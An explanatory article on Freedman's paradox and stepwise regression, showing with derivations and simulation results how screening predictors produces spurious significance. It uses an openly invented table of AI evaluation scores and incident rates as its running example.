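# Freedman's paradox and the choice of AI evaluations that predict real-world incidents

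## Choosing predictors by significance: the background

Freedman's paradox arises when an analyst uses the same data to pick out variables that seem related to an outcome and then to test them. Variables with no connection to the outcome can then look statistically significant, often several at a time. The paradox is named after David Freedman, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, who published the result in 1983. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt 2015) gives the example of an analyst who wants to explain blood pressure from hundreds of measures of what people eat. The analyst keeps only the foods whose consumption rises with blood pressure in the data, fits an equation to them and reports how significant the fit is. The reported significance doesn't account for the foods the analyst discarded.

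Anyone who studies AI models this way risks the same mistake. By release, a model usually has scores on many evaluations, which are tests of a capability or a safety-related behaviour. To learn which scores predict harm, a researcher might try comparing past models' scores with what happened after release, then keeping the evaluations whose scores correlate with those outcomes.

### The table

Suppose someone has collected records on 40 released models and 20 evaluations, with every figure below invented:

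| Model | Cyberattack tasks (0–100) | Biology knowledge (0–100) | Jailbreak resistance (0–100) | … 17 more evaluations | Harm: incidents per million users in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 22 | 61 | 70 | … | 0.8 |
| Model 2 | 47 | 58 | 91 | … | 3.1 |
| Model 3 | 51 | 79 | 64 | … | 2.2 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Model 40 | 83 | 88 | 86 | … | 5.4 |

Jailbreak resistance measures how often attempts to get past a model's safeguards fail. An incident is a recorded event in which a deployed AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Real incident records have their own problems, but we assume for now that the last column is accurate. Each evaluation column is a predictor, a variable that an analyst uses to explain or forecast an outcome. A noise predictor is a column with no real relation to harm, and nobody can identify one just by looking at it.

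A developer deciding whether to release model 41 has its scores but no harm record, because the public has not used it yet. If high scores on the cyberattack tasks went with more incidents among the first 40 models, a high score for model 41 is a reason to add safeguards or hold it back. A regulator who wants to write a threshold into a rule has to name an evaluation, and every developer then has to run it, even if it has nothing to do with harm. Funders have to choose which tests to build and maintain, and money spent on a test that predicts nothing is not available for one that might. All three would like evidence to settle choices that are now mostly a matter of judgement. But an analyst can get a list of evaluations that appear to predict incidents from such a table even when all 20 are noise.

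### Reading a regression

Linear regression, the standard tool here, finds the weighted sum of the scores that comes closest to the harm column:

harm = b₀ + b₁ × (score 1) + b₂ × (score 2) + … + b₂₀ × (score 20) + error

"Closest" means that the sum of the squared errors over the 40 models is as small as possible. Each weight b is called a coefficient. If the coefficient for cyberattack tasks is 0.08, a model that scores ten points higher on those tasks has on average 0.8 more incidents per million users, among models with the same scores on the other 19 evaluations.

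R² is the share of the variation in harm that the fitted equation accounts for, from 0 to 1. It cannot fall when the analyst adds a column, even a column of random digits, so a high R² from many columns and few rows is weak evidence that the columns predict harm.

The t-test of one coefficient divides the estimate by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. An estimate of 0.08 with a standard error of 0.03 gives t = 2.67. To judge whether that is large, the analyst converts it to a p-value. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. Here the model assumes that the true coefficient is zero, and the p-value is about 0.015, below the conventional significance threshold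 of 0.05. The ASA statement warns against reading such a p-value as a 1.5% chance that the evaluation is noise.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, here about 0.02 to 0.14. Across repeated samples, 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true coefficient.

The F-test assesses the whole equation by testing the hypothesis that all 20 predictor coefficients are zero. Its statistic is F = (R²/20) / ((1 − R²)/19), where 19 is the 40 models minus the 21 coefficients, counting the constant. In this table, even an R² as high as 0.5 gives an F of 0.95, and noise alone yields values around 1. The F-test therefore accounts for the number of columns, as long as the analyst enters the right number.

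### Forward selection and backward elimination

Few people want an equation with 20 evaluations, and many of them will have p-values that aren't significant. Stepwise selection is a family of automatic procedures that add or remove predictors one at a time, using a significance test or a similar rule.

Forward selection begins with an equation that contains only a constant. The analyst fits 20 separate equations with one evaluation each and finds the evaluation with the smallest p-value. If that p-value is below a preset entry threshold, the analyst adds the evaluation to the equation. The analyst then fits 19 equations that each contain the first selected evaluation and one of the others, and adds the new evaluation with the smallest p-value on the same condition. The procedure stops when no remaining evaluation has a p-value below the threshold.

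In backward elimination, the analyst instead starts by fitting all 20 evaluations at once, then drops the one with the largest p-value if it is above a removal threshold and refits the equation. The analyst repeats this until every remaining evaluation has a p-value below the threshold. Ding (2024) points out in *Linear Model and Extensions* that this works only when the table has more rows than predictors.

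A mixed version adds evaluations as in forward selection but rechecks those already included after each addition. Penn State's *Stepwise Regression* works through an example that uses four ingredients to predict the heat that 13 batches of cement give off as they harden. The fourth ingredient enters first, with a p-value of 0.001, followed by the first and then the second. But the second and fourth are strongly correlated, and once both are in the equation, the p-value of the fourth rises to 0.205 and the procedure removes it, even though it is the strongest single predictor. Strongly correlated evaluation scores would produce the same sort of changes in which predictors are included.

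The thresholds for adding and removing variables are looser than most readers of the final result would guess. Penn State uses 0.15 for both, which *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2009) reports as the default in the statistics package SAS. In SPSS, a variable enters at 0.05 and leaves at 0.10, according to IBM's *Criteria for Variable Selection (REGRESSION command)*. The gap keeps the same variable from being added and removed repeatedly, which could happen if the entry threshold were looser than the removal threshold. Some analysts avoid p-values and use the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit and penalizes each extra variable. But *Variable selection* (Heinze, Wallisch and Dunkler, 2018) shows that when two equations differ by one variable, choosing by AIC amounts to a significance test at a threshold of 0.157.

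Stepwise methods add or remove one predictor at a time to avoid fitting every possible equation. With 20 evaluations there are 2²⁰ possible equations, a little over a million, and every further evaluation doubles the number. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Variable Selection* (2015) treat this computing burden as the only real justification for stepwise methods.

Screening is a cruder method in which the analyst fits an equation with all the predictors, drops every predictor with a small test statistic at once, and refits the equation on the same data. It needs no special software, and people often do it without thinking of it as a procedure. The statistics blog freerangestats.info (2024) counts it as stepwise regression when someone looks over a first set of results and removes a variable because its p-value is not significant. It describes the practice as still fairly popular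 but frowned on by well-informed statisticians.

### The paradox

Whichever selection method the analyst uses, the software reports a t-test for each of the few retained predictors and an F-test for all of them together. The p-values from these tests are naive p-values, meaning that the software computes them as if the analyst had chosen the predictors before anyone saw the data. The output is therefore identical to what the analyst would get by choosing the same evaluations in advance.

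The p-values are correct for the colleague, because a noise predictor chosen without reference to this table will be significant at the 0.05 level 5% of the time. The analyst who used the table to select predictors no longer has that guarantee. According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, the standard tests require the choice of model to be independent of the data used for the tests. The notes apply this condition even to removing a variable because it is insignificant.

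*Valid F-screening in linear regression* (2025) concerns analysts who look at individual t-tests only after the overall F-test is significant. It starts with the simplest case, a table with a single predictor that is pure noise. With one predictor, F is t squared, so the two tests have the same p-value. In 95 out of 100 such tables, the F-test's p-value is above 0.05 and the analyst stops. In the other five, the analyst goes on to the t-test, which is significant every time. Although both tests are calculated correctly, the t-test's false-alarm rate is 5% across all the tables but 100% among those where the analyst looks at it.

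The result is a paradox because dropping weak variables seems cautious but undermines the tests that follow. The equation is shorter and the remaining predictors have passed two tests, but the second test is not an independent check, because these predictors were kept for their chance agreement with the same harm column. The F-test also loses its safeguard, since the analyst now enters only the five surviving evaluations, although the search covered 20.

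In "A Note on Screening Regression Equations", published in *The American Statistician*, Freedman filled a table of 100 rows with random numbers, using 50 columns as predictors and one as the outcome, so every predictor was noise. He fitted a regression with all 50 predictors, dropped those with p-values above 0.25 and refitted. In the second equation, the remaining predictors seemed to have a real relationship with the outcome. He also derived formulas to show that this result was not peculiar to one simulation. Lukacs and colleagues quote his summary that uncritical use of standard methods leads to "models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power".

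He limited that warning to cases with many unrelated variables and no clear specification in advance. Regression developed in astronomy, where analysts know from the theory of orbits which quantities belong in the equation, so the paradox has little scope there. In the social sciences, Freedman (1997) wrote, investigators have "only vague ideas as to the relevant variables and their causal order". *On the Impact of Variable Selection in Fitting Regression Equations*, a 1988 conference paper, also describes people fitting an equation, dropping variables and refitting it when theory is weak.

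The table of AI models looks more like the second situation. There is no accepted theory of whether biology knowledge or jailbreak resistance should drive recorded incidents, or in what combination. The table also tends to have few rows and many columns, because adding a column takes only a new test, while adding a row means building and releasing a new model, then waiting to see what goes wrong. According to Freerangestats.info, stepwise selection performs worse with small samples, strong correlation among the predictors and weak explanatory power. The first two are likely here, and the third would not be surprising.

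### What the list is for

How much the paradox matters depends on how the retained evaluations will be used. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that researchers routinely confuse causal explanation with prediction, and that the two call for different models even on the same data. For evaluations, it helps to distinguish between forecasting harm, identifying which evaluations matter, and estimating how much each one matters.

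Forecasting is the purpose least harmed by a wrong equation. The developer with model 41 wants a good guess at its incident rate and need not care whether the equation is true. Shmueli splits the expected error of a forecast into the unavoidable scatter of the outcome, the squared bias from a wrong equation, and the variance from estimating that equation on a limited sample. A wrong but simple equation can therefore beat the correct one if it reduces the variance by more than it adds in squared bias. If two evaluations carry nearly the same information, either will do. Selection can even help, since Heinze and colleagues note that it often reduces the error in the coefficients of weak or noise predictors. But it misleads the analyst about how good the forecasts are. Ding simulates 200 rows with 40 predictors, of which only ten are real. The error on the data used for the fit keeps falling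 until all 40 predictors are included, but the error on a fresh set of 200 rows is lowest at ten and then rises. The forecaster will eventually be able to check the forecast against model 41's incident record.

Noise predictors are a bigger problem for a regulator than for a forecaster, because a rule has to name evaluations, and naming one that is only noise is an error even if the overall forecast is good. Significance would be a doubtful guide to importance even if selection did not add noise predictors to the list. The Carnegie Mellon University notes show that the t-statistic grows with the size of the coefficient, the number of rows and the spread of the predictor, and shrinks when the predictor overlaps with others. So a trivial evaluation with widely spread scores can be highly significant, while an important one that is strongly correlated with three others may not be.

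Estimating effect sizes may be the hardest of the three, because selecting evaluations by significance biases the estimates even when the relation to harm is real. Suppose jailbreak resistance has a real but slight relation to harm. In most samples it will miss the significance threshold. It will pass mainly when chance has exaggerated the relation, so published coefficients are, on average, too large. Lukacs and colleagues treat this as a milder form of the bias in Freedman's paradox. A funder who compares evaluations by the size of their coefficients would be relying on inflated numbers, with more inflation for evaluations more weakly related to harm.

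A coefficient's meaning also depends on which other predictors are in the equation. Heinze and colleagues fit several equations for body fat. With weight as the only predictor, each extra kilogram goes with 0.42 percentage points more fat. Once abdomen circumference is added, each extra kilogram goes with 0.29 points less. Both numbers are sound, but the second compares people with the same abdomen circumference, among whom the heavier ones tend to be leaner. If a stepwise procedure selects which evaluations to keep, it also determines what each coefficient measures, and the analyst may never notice the change.

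## The derivation: why noise passes the test after screening

Freedman's 1983 note gives formulas for how much screening distorts the tests in a case that can be worked out by hand. The table has n rows and k predictors, all of them noise. Freedman let n and k grow together, with k/n approaching a fixed number ρ, and calculated the limits of R² and F. The derivation assumes that the outcome is normally distributed, the rows are independent, and the predictor columns are uncorrelated with one another. In Freedman's own example, ρ is 0.5, as it is in the invented table of 40 models and 20 evaluations.

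### The first fit

Suppose the outcome has variance 1, so its total variation, the sum of its squared deviations from the mean over n rows, is about n. If the predictors are uncorrelated, the variation that the regression assigns to one does not depend on the others. Let Z be a predictor's estimated coefficient divided by its true standard error. For a noise predictor, Z follows the standard normal distribution, and the predictor accounts for Z² of the outcome's total variation by chance. Z² averages 1, so k noise predictors account for about k of the total n, and R² tends to ρ.

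F divides the variation per predictor by the leftover variation per residual degree of freedom, of which there are n − k if we ignore the constant:

F = (R²/k) / ((1 − R²)/(n − k)) → (ρ/ρ) / ((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ)) = 1

The F-test still works at this stage and gives a false alarm in only 5% of tables. Ding shows that under pure noise R² exactly follows a beta distribution with mean k/(n − 1). For k = 20 useless evaluations and n = 40 models, the mean is 0.51 and the standard deviation is 0.11, so an R² of 0.6 would be unremarkable.

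### The noise that survives

The analyst now keeps only the predictors whose |Z| exceeds a cut-off λ, chosen so that a noise predictor passes with probability α. About αk predictors survive. In practice the true standard error is unknown, so the analyst uses the t-statistic, which nearly equals Z in a large table because the first fit estimates the standard error well.

To find R² in the second fit, we need the amount of squared noise that these survivors carry. Call it g per original predictor, meaning the average of Z² over all k predictors when the discarded ones count as zero. The result is

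g = α + 2λφ(λ)

where φ is the normal density, the height of the bell curve. The proof takes one step of calculus. The slope of −zφ(z) is z²φ(z) − φ(z), so the area under z²φ(z) to the right of λ equals the area under φ(z) to the right of λ, which is α/2, plus λφ(λ). Doubling this to include the left tail gives g. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, uses the same identity to measure the cost of searching for predictors.

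If the survivors were an ordinary sample of noise, their squares would average 1 and g would equal α. The extra 2λφ(λ) arises because the analyst picked the survivors for their large squares.

### The second fit

Because the predictors are uncorrelated, removing some of them leaves the coefficients of the others unchanged. The survivors therefore account for the same gk units of variation as before, and R² tends to gρ. The software now counts αk predictors and n − αk residual degrees of freedom, which gives

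F → (g/α) / [(1 − gρ)/(1 − αρ)]

In Freedman's example, n = 100, k = 50 and α = 0.25. The cut-off λ is about 1.15, where the bell curve's height is 0.206, so g = 0.25 + 2 × 1.15 × 0.206, or about 0.72. The quarter of the predictors that pass the screen account for almost three quarters of the squared noise, so R² falls only from 0.50 to 0.36, while F rises from 1 to about 4.0. With 12 or 13 predictors and 87 residual degrees of freedom, an F of 4.0 has a naive p-value below 0.001.

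The 100 units of variation divide up as follows:

| Part of the table | Degrees of freedom | Units of squared noise | Units per degree of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained predictors | 12.5 | 36.2 | 2.89 |
| Discarded predictors | 37.5 | 13.8 | 0.37 |
| Residual, first fit | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Residual, second fit | 87.5 | 63.8 | 0.73 |

The F of 4.0 is 2.89 divided by 0.73. The numerator is too large because it contains only the predictors with large chance effects. The denominator is too small because the discarded predictors add 37.5 degrees of freedom to the residual but only 13.8 units of noise. The analyst discarded them because they had little noise, but the software counts their degrees of freedom like any others. It therefore estimates the residual variance at 0.73 when the true value is 1.

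The small residual variance also distorts the individual t-tests. It multiplies standard errors by the square root of 0.73, or about 0.85. Significance at the 5% level requires a t-statistic above 1.99 in absolute value, which a survivor now reaches with a |Z| of 1.70. About 9% of noise predictors have a |Z| that large, so around 4.5 of the original 50 end up significant. All of them are among the 12.5 survivors. An analyst who trusted the p-values would expect 0.6 false positives in that group.

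In the table of AI models, the same screen would leave about five of the 20 evaluations, again with an R² near 0.36 and an F near 4. The naive p-value would be below 0.01, and one or two of the five would be individually significant. These figures are rough because the formulas describe large tables and this one has only 40 rows. Even at 100 rows the formulas are not exact. Randomly generated columns always correlate a little by chance, which helps explain why the 1,000 simulated tables in *Freedman's paradox* (Alexej, 2017) had an average F of 3.3.

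### More rows and stricter thresholds

More data would correct only the denominator of F, the residual variance. With 5,000 rows and the same 50 noise predictors, ρ would be 0.01 and the residual variance would be almost exactly right. But F would still be about 2.9, because g/α does not depend on the number of rows, and the naive p-value would still be below 0.001. The only visible warning would be an R² below 0.01.

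When rows are scarce, the test's denominator also affects the chance of a false alarm. Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992) warn in *The problem of underestimating the residual error variance in forward stepwise regression* that the actual chance can be very different from the nominal one, and that this becomes a practical concern once there is more than one variable for every four observations (L. S. Freedman is a different statistician from David Freedman). The table of AI models has two. They also find the problem more serious in logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes, which a researcher might well choose if the harm column recorded only whether a model had caused a serious incident.

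A stricter screen makes the final F larger. With ρ still at 0.5, a 5% screen leaves 2.5 of the 50 predictors on average, and F is about 6.3. A 50% screen leaves 25 on average, and F is about 2.6. Someone who tightens the threshold to be careful gets a shorter list with fewer noise predictors, but the F-test for that list is more misleading.

### The cost of the search

Another way to see the error is to count the parameters the second equation effectively uses. Wang, Zhao and Fan (2023), in *Degrees of Freedom*, explain that an equation with k predictors uses k degrees of freedom if the predictors were named in advance, and more if they were the best k found in a search. Degrees of freedom here measure how closely the fitted values follow the noise in the outcome. Formally, they are the covariance between each fitted value and its observed value, summed over the rows and divided by the noise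 variance.

Tibshirani calls the excess "search degrees of freedom". With uncorrelated predictors, the penalized best-subset search he studies reduces to keeping every coefficient above a cut-off, as Freedman's screen does. Under pure noise, the search degrees of freedom are 2kλφ(λ), which is 23.7 in Freedman's example. Adding the 12.5 retained predictors gives 36.2, which is gk. The software counts only the 12.5 parameters, although the equation has used about 36 degrees of freedom. If we put 36.2 into the F formula instead, F returns to 1. This corrects the average F but doesn't produce a valid p-value, which requires the methods described under corrections.

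Searching adds no overfitting if the analyst always keeps every predictor or none. Tibshirani shows that under pure noise the search adds the most overfitting when the cut-off is one standard error, which keeps about 32% of the predictors. With 100 predictors, the search then adds as much overfitting as fitting nearly 50 extra parameters. Freedman's 25% screen is close to this worst case.

The effective number of parameters also determines how well the equation forecasts. Tibshirani notes that the expected squared error on fresh outcomes exceeds the error on the original data by twice the degrees of freedom times the noise variance. In Freedman's example, the second equation has a total squared error of 63.8 on the data used to fit it. On fresh outcomes for the same 100 rows, its expected error is 63.8 + 2 × 36.2, or about 136. Screening did improve on the full equation with all 50 predictors,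 which has an expected error of 150, but always guessing the average would give an error of only about 100.

### Weak effects that are real

The same arithmetic shows how much selection exaggerates effects that do exist. Suppose the coefficient for cyberattack tasks is truly 0.03, with a standard error of 0.03. To be significant at the 5% level in a large table, the estimate must be at least about 0.06 in absolute value, so every significant estimate is at least about twice the true size.

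For the average, write the true effect as μ standard errors. The analyst keeps the estimate only if its size exceeds λ standard errors, and the average of the estimates that survive is

μ + [φ(λ − μ) − φ(λ + μ)] / P(kept)

where P(kept) is the chance that the estimate passes. The fraction is the exaggeration, which is positive whenever μ is positive. The formula gives these values, with effects in standard errors:

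| True effect | Chance of passing a 25% screen | Average estimate if kept | Chance of passing a 5% screen | Average estimate if kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 1.22 | 8% | 1.99 |
| 1 | 46% | 1.78 | 17% | 2.45 |
| 2 | 80% | 2.34 | 52% | 2.77 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 4.01 | 98% | 4.05 |

Among estimates that pass a 5% screen, an effect of half a standard error is estimated at four times its true size on average, while an effect of four standard errors is almost unchanged. A reader who sees only these estimates would think the weaker effect was about half as large as the stronger, when it is an eighth as large. About one in eleven of the surviving estimates of the weaker effect also has the wrong sign, which for an evaluation would mean treating a warning sign as reassurance.

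When the effect is real, more rows of data help, unlike with pure noise. They shrink the standard error, so an effect of the same size falls lower in the table, where there is little exaggeration.

### The difference from multiple testing

Multiple testing, the problem that many tests produce some false alarms, explains only part of this. An analyst who tests 50 noise predictors at the 5% level expects 2.5 false alarms and, if the tests are independent, has a 92% chance of at least one. But each of the 50 p-values in the first fit is correct taken by itself. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. In the first fit, this gives a threshold of 0.001, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

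After screening, a predictor's p-value is wrong even if no other predictor is tested. A noise predictor that has passed the 25% screen has a 0.05/0.25, or 20%, chance of also being significant at the 5% level, even with the correct standard error. The shrunken standard error in Freedman's example raises this chance to about 36%.

A multiple-testing correction limits false alarms across all the tables an analyst might have drawn. An analyst who looks at individual coefficients only after a significant overall F-test needs a limit on the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis given that the test took place, which *Valid F-screening in linear regression* calls the selective Type 1 error. The paper credits Olshen (1973) with pointing out this distinction, and its simulations show that multiple-testing corrections do not limit the selective error.

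In Freedman's example, a Bonferroni correction applied to the second fit does not hold the chance of at least one false alarm to 5%. Dividing 0.05 by the 12.5 surviving predictors gives a threshold of 0.004, at which the large-table approximation puts that chance at about 44%. Dividing by all 50 original predictors lowers it only to about 17%, because the second fit underestimates the residual variance. A regulator who reads that a study "corrected for multiple comparisons" would therefore need to know which fit the p-values came from and how many comparisons the correction covered.

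### When the assumptions fail

Few real tables consist entirely of noise, but Tibshirani's calculations suggest that assuming they do matters little if the real effects are weak. With ten real effects of one standard error among 100 predictors, the search adds almost the same number of degrees of freedom as with none. With ten effects of eight standard errors, the search finds the same ten predictors every time and adds almost no degrees of freedom, as long as the cut-off is set to keep ten. If the cut-off keeps only about five of them, the search adds more than 30 degrees of freedom, because many different sets of five fit about equally well.

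The assumptions of normality and independent rows are harder to defend for incidents. One model with a very high incident rate can dominate a column of 40 numbers. Successive models from one developer also share training methods and users, so 40 models may provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones. The effective ratio of predictors to rows would then be above 0.5.

The least realistic assumption for evaluations is that the predictors are uncorrelated. When scores rise and fall together, dropping one evaluation changes the coefficients of the rest, and the formulas for g and F no longer hold exactly. Tibshirani found no simple formula for this case and simulated it with 20 rows and ten predictors in two groups, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 within each group. Some predictors had real effects. When the search kept slightly fewer than three predictors on average, it used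 about nine degrees of freedom.

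## Simulations: how often noise survives and how far effects are overstated

Freedman's formulas describe a very large table whose columns are uncorrelated, but simulations can use tables of realistic size. The researcher fills each table with random numbers and so knows which predictors are noise. Running the selection procedure on many such tables shows how often its output is wrong.

### Freedman's design with 1,000 tables

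Freedman's own simulation in 1983 had ten repetitions. In 2017 the statistics blogger Alexej repeated it with 1,000 tables, keeping the 100 rows, the 50 noise predictors and the 25% screen. The averages were:

| | First fit, all 50 predictors | Second fit, after screening | Freedman's formula for the second fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| F | 1.05 | 3.28 | 4.0 |
| p-value of the F-test | 0.50 | 0.011 | below 0.001 |

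The first fit gives the expected result, since p-values from a valid test of pure noise are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. The average p-value of 0.011 after screening understates how misleading the second fit usually is. An F of 3.28 with about 12 predictors has a p-value below 0.001, so a minority of tables with weaker fits must be raising the average.

The simulated F and R² are still lower than the formula predicts. Laurence Freedman and Pee noticed the same gap in 1989 and traced it to chance correlations among the independently generated columns. In the first fit, a predictor's t-statistic depends only on the part of its column that the other 49 columns cannot reproduce. With 100 rows, 49 unrelated columns reproduce about half of any column by chance. After the analyst drops about 37 of them, the t-statistic of each remaining predictor depends on most of its column.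 The newly included part did not affect the screening, so it correlates with the outcome no better than ordinary noise does, and it dilutes the part that passed. The formula therefore somewhat exaggerates the damage in a table of this size, though an analyst who sees an F of 3.28 will be just as confident as one who sees 4.0.

### Confidence intervals that miss the truth

Lukacs and colleagues simulated 10,000 tables with 40 rows and 20 noise predictors, the same dimensions as the invented table of AI models. They ran stepwise selection on each table, with a threshold of 0.15 for both entry and removal. They then checked whether the 95% confidence interval for each selected predictor contained the true coefficient, which was zero. On average, only 41.9% of the intervals did.

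A 95% interval excludes zero exactly when the t-test's p-value is below 0.05. The interval for a retained noise predictor, whose true coefficient is zero, is therefore right only if the p-value is between 0.05 and 0.15. If selection only removed predictors with p-values above 0.15, the remaining p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.15, and two thirds of the intervals would contain zero. With stepwise selection, the share is smaller because the procedure picks the smallest available p-value at each step and because the estimated residual variance shrinks as predictors enter.

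At a selection threshold of 0.05, every retained predictor is significant, so the 95% intervals for noise predictors all exclude the true value of zero and their coverage is 0%. Fewer noise predictors pass the stricter threshold. With 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one passes falls from 96% at 0.15 to 64% at 0.05. Harrell, in *Multivariable Modeling Strategies*, also warns against using thresholds below 0.05 to correct for multiple testing, because they increase the bias in the estimates that survive.

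The retained coefficients form two clusters, one on each side of zero, with a gap around zero, the true value. They are technically unbiased because they still average zero over thousands of tables, but this doesn't help someone who has only one table, because each retained coefficient in it is away from zero.

In a second experiment, again with 40 rows, Lukacs and colleagues gave one of eight predictors a real but weak slope of 0.05. When stepwise selection kept this predictor, its estimated slope averaged 0.168, more than three times its true value. The standard error in such a table is about 0.16, so the true slope is about a third of a standard error. For an effect of that size, the earlier formula for the average surviving estimate also gives 0.168.

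The same arithmetic shows that a typical study would be further off than this average suggests. To pass at 0.15, an estimate has to be at least about 0.23 in absolute size. The passing estimates with the right sign average about 0.31, six times the true slope. Nearly a quarter of the estimates that pass have the wrong sign, and these average about −0.29. The average of 0.168 combines the two groups, and hardly any single table would produce it.

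### Averaging a million equations

Lukacs and colleagues propose that the analyst stop choosing one equation and average over all of them. With 20 predictors this means fitting 1,048,576 equations and scoring each by a version of the AIC corrected for small samples:

AICc = −2 log L + 2K + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

L is the likelihood, which is higher the better the equation fits, K is the number of estimated parameters and n is the number of rows. Lower scores are better. Because of the last term, each extra predictor adds more to the penalty than the one before. With 40 rows, the first predictor adds 2.3 and the eleventh adds 4.4.

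Each equation then receives a weight that depends on Δ, the gap between its score and the lowest score:

weight of equation j = exp(−Δⱼ/2) / (sum of exp(−Δ/2) over all equations)

An equation two points behind the best one gets 37% of the best one's weight. A predictor's averaged coefficient is the weighted mean of its coefficients in all the equations, with zero used for equations that omit it. A predictor that appears mainly in poorly scoring equations therefore has an averaged coefficient near zero.

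The variance of the averaged coefficient combines the sampling variance within each equation and the squared distance between that equation's coefficient and the average. The second part measures how much the estimates differ across equations. Stepwise selection leaves it out, because it reports the standard error from the selected equation as if no other had been considered.

In 1,000 all-noise tables, the resulting intervals contained zero between 94.4% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the predictor. For the weak slope of 0.05, the averaged estimate had a mean of 0.031, which is too low but much closer to the true slope than 0.168.

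These tests favour the method, because pulling estimates towards zero works well when the true effects are zero or close to it. Lukacs and colleagues call the all-noise table an extreme case and expect a real study to include at least a few predictors that matter.

They also note that an average over many equations may combine coefficients that mean different things, because a coefficient's meaning depends on the other predictors in the equation, as in the body-fat example. They say this can't happen when the predictors are unrelated to one another, as theirs were, but it would be a serious concern for evaluation scores that rise and fall together. For real research, they recommend starting from a small set of equations that past research or theory makes plausible, rather than fitting every possible equation, but there is little theory to draw on for AI incidents.

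Lukacs and colleagues write that picking the single equation with the best AICc and reporting its intervals would give results similar to those of stepwise selection. A newer method, the lasso, can also keep noise predictors. It fits all the predictors together but penalizes the total size of the coefficients, which shrinks them and sets some to exactly zero. *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection* (2026) applies it to Cox models, which analyse the time until an event. In one group of simulations, the average number of noise predictors retained rose from 6.4 to 11.1 as the samples grew. Coverage for those predictors fell from 94% to 77%, against a nominal 90%, even though the intervals came from rerunning the selection on resampled data.

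### Tables that contain real predictors

Most analysts who use stepwise selection believe that some of their predictors are real, so the share of noise among the retained predictors matters more to them than what happens when every predictor is noise. Derksen and Keselman studied this share in 1992 with 250 simulations and 12, 18 or 24 candidate predictors. Between 20% and 74% of the retained predictors were noise, depending on the conditions, and the final equation usually contained fewer than half of the real ones. The number of noise predictors in the equation rose with the number of candidates. Extra rows of data made little practical difference to how many real predictors stepwise selection found.

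Smith (2018), in *Step away from stepwise*, extended this to as many as 1,000 candidates, with a million simulated tables for each setting. Exactly five predictors were real in every table. Smith used forward selection at a threshold of 0.05, fitted the equation on 100 rows and tested its forecasts on another 100. At a middling level of noise in the outcome, the averages were:

| Candidates | Predictors retained | Retained predictors that are noise | Tables where all five real predictors were found | Average error, rows used for fitting | Average error, fresh rows |
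|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 6% | 60% | 15.5 | 16.9 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 37% | 55% | 14.4 | 18.1 |
| 100 | 10.7 | 60% | 50% | 12.8 | 19.9 |
| 200 | 26.8 | 85% | 42% | 7.8 | 22.3 |

The simulation with 50 candidates has the same ratio of predictors to rows as the table of AI models, and more than a third of the predictors on its list are noise. Smith made the test easier by deliberately leaving out weak effects. The real coefficients were about 2.5 to 5 standard errors, so a list of evaluations with weaker links to harm would probably contain a larger share of noise.

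The last two columns show that going from 10 candidates to 200 halves the error on the rows used for fitting but raises it by about a third on fresh rows. With 200 candidates, the selected equation forecasts slightly worse than always guessing the average outcome, which would give an error of about 21.

Smith also ran a version in which each predictor drifts from row to row, as a series recorded over time might. With 50 candidates, 43% of the retained predictors were noise, only a little more than before, but the average error was 14.9 on the rows used for fitting and 44.0 on fresh ones. Scores on AI evaluations also tend to move in one direction as newer models come out, so a forecast of the next model's incidents based on the last 40 models may be much less accurate than its fit to those 40 suggests.

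The severity of the problem depends heavily on the ratio of predictors to rows. Laurence Freedman and colleagues, who warned about using more than one predictor for every four rows (see the derivation), judged stepwise selection by a fairly lenient standard. If all the predictors are noise, the procedure should have a 5% chance of keeping a given predictor and finding it significant at the 5% level. The standard is lenient because it doesn't require the retained predictors' p-values to be correct, only that the whole procedure produce no more false alarms than a single valid test of each predictor. David Freedman's example, with one predictor for every two rows, fails even this standard because the chance is about 9%.

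The same problem arises in logistic regression, where it is more serious. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, had data on whether 60 pilots would take off into simulated bad weather, with more than 60 candidate predictors. Its researchers found that they could easily get "significant" logistic models from random numbers, even when they kept to the conventional limit of one predictor for every ten cases. The limit didn't prevent this because it applied only to the predictors in the model, and the researchers had searched through all 60 or more to choose them.

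### What stepwise selection does well

The case for stepwise selection rests mostly on forecasting. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) compared the three methods on simulated tables with real predictors, over a wide range of sizes and noise levels. An earlier study had found that best subset selection, which looks for the best-fitting equation of each size, forecast much better than forward selection. Hastie and colleagues found almost no difference between the two, and forward selection was far faster.

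The earlier study had used AIC on the original data to decide how many predictors forward selection should keep. Hastie and colleagues let every method make that choice on a separate validation set with as many rows as the original, and forward selection then did as well as the methods it had trailed. So the result supports stepwise selection for an analyst who has a second dataset to tune it on. An analyst with 40 models in total would have to set aside half of them for tuning.

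Forward selection did better than the lasso when the predictors explained much of the outcome and worse when they explained little. With 100 rows and ten predictors, five of which belonged in the true equation, the two methods performed equally well when that equation accounted for about 55% of the variation. Hastie and colleagues consider 20% more typical of noisy observational data, which would favour the lasso. But the differences in forecasting accuracy were small in absolute terms. In the hardest setting, with 50 rows and 1,000 predictors, every method could do worse than guessing the average when the signal was weak.

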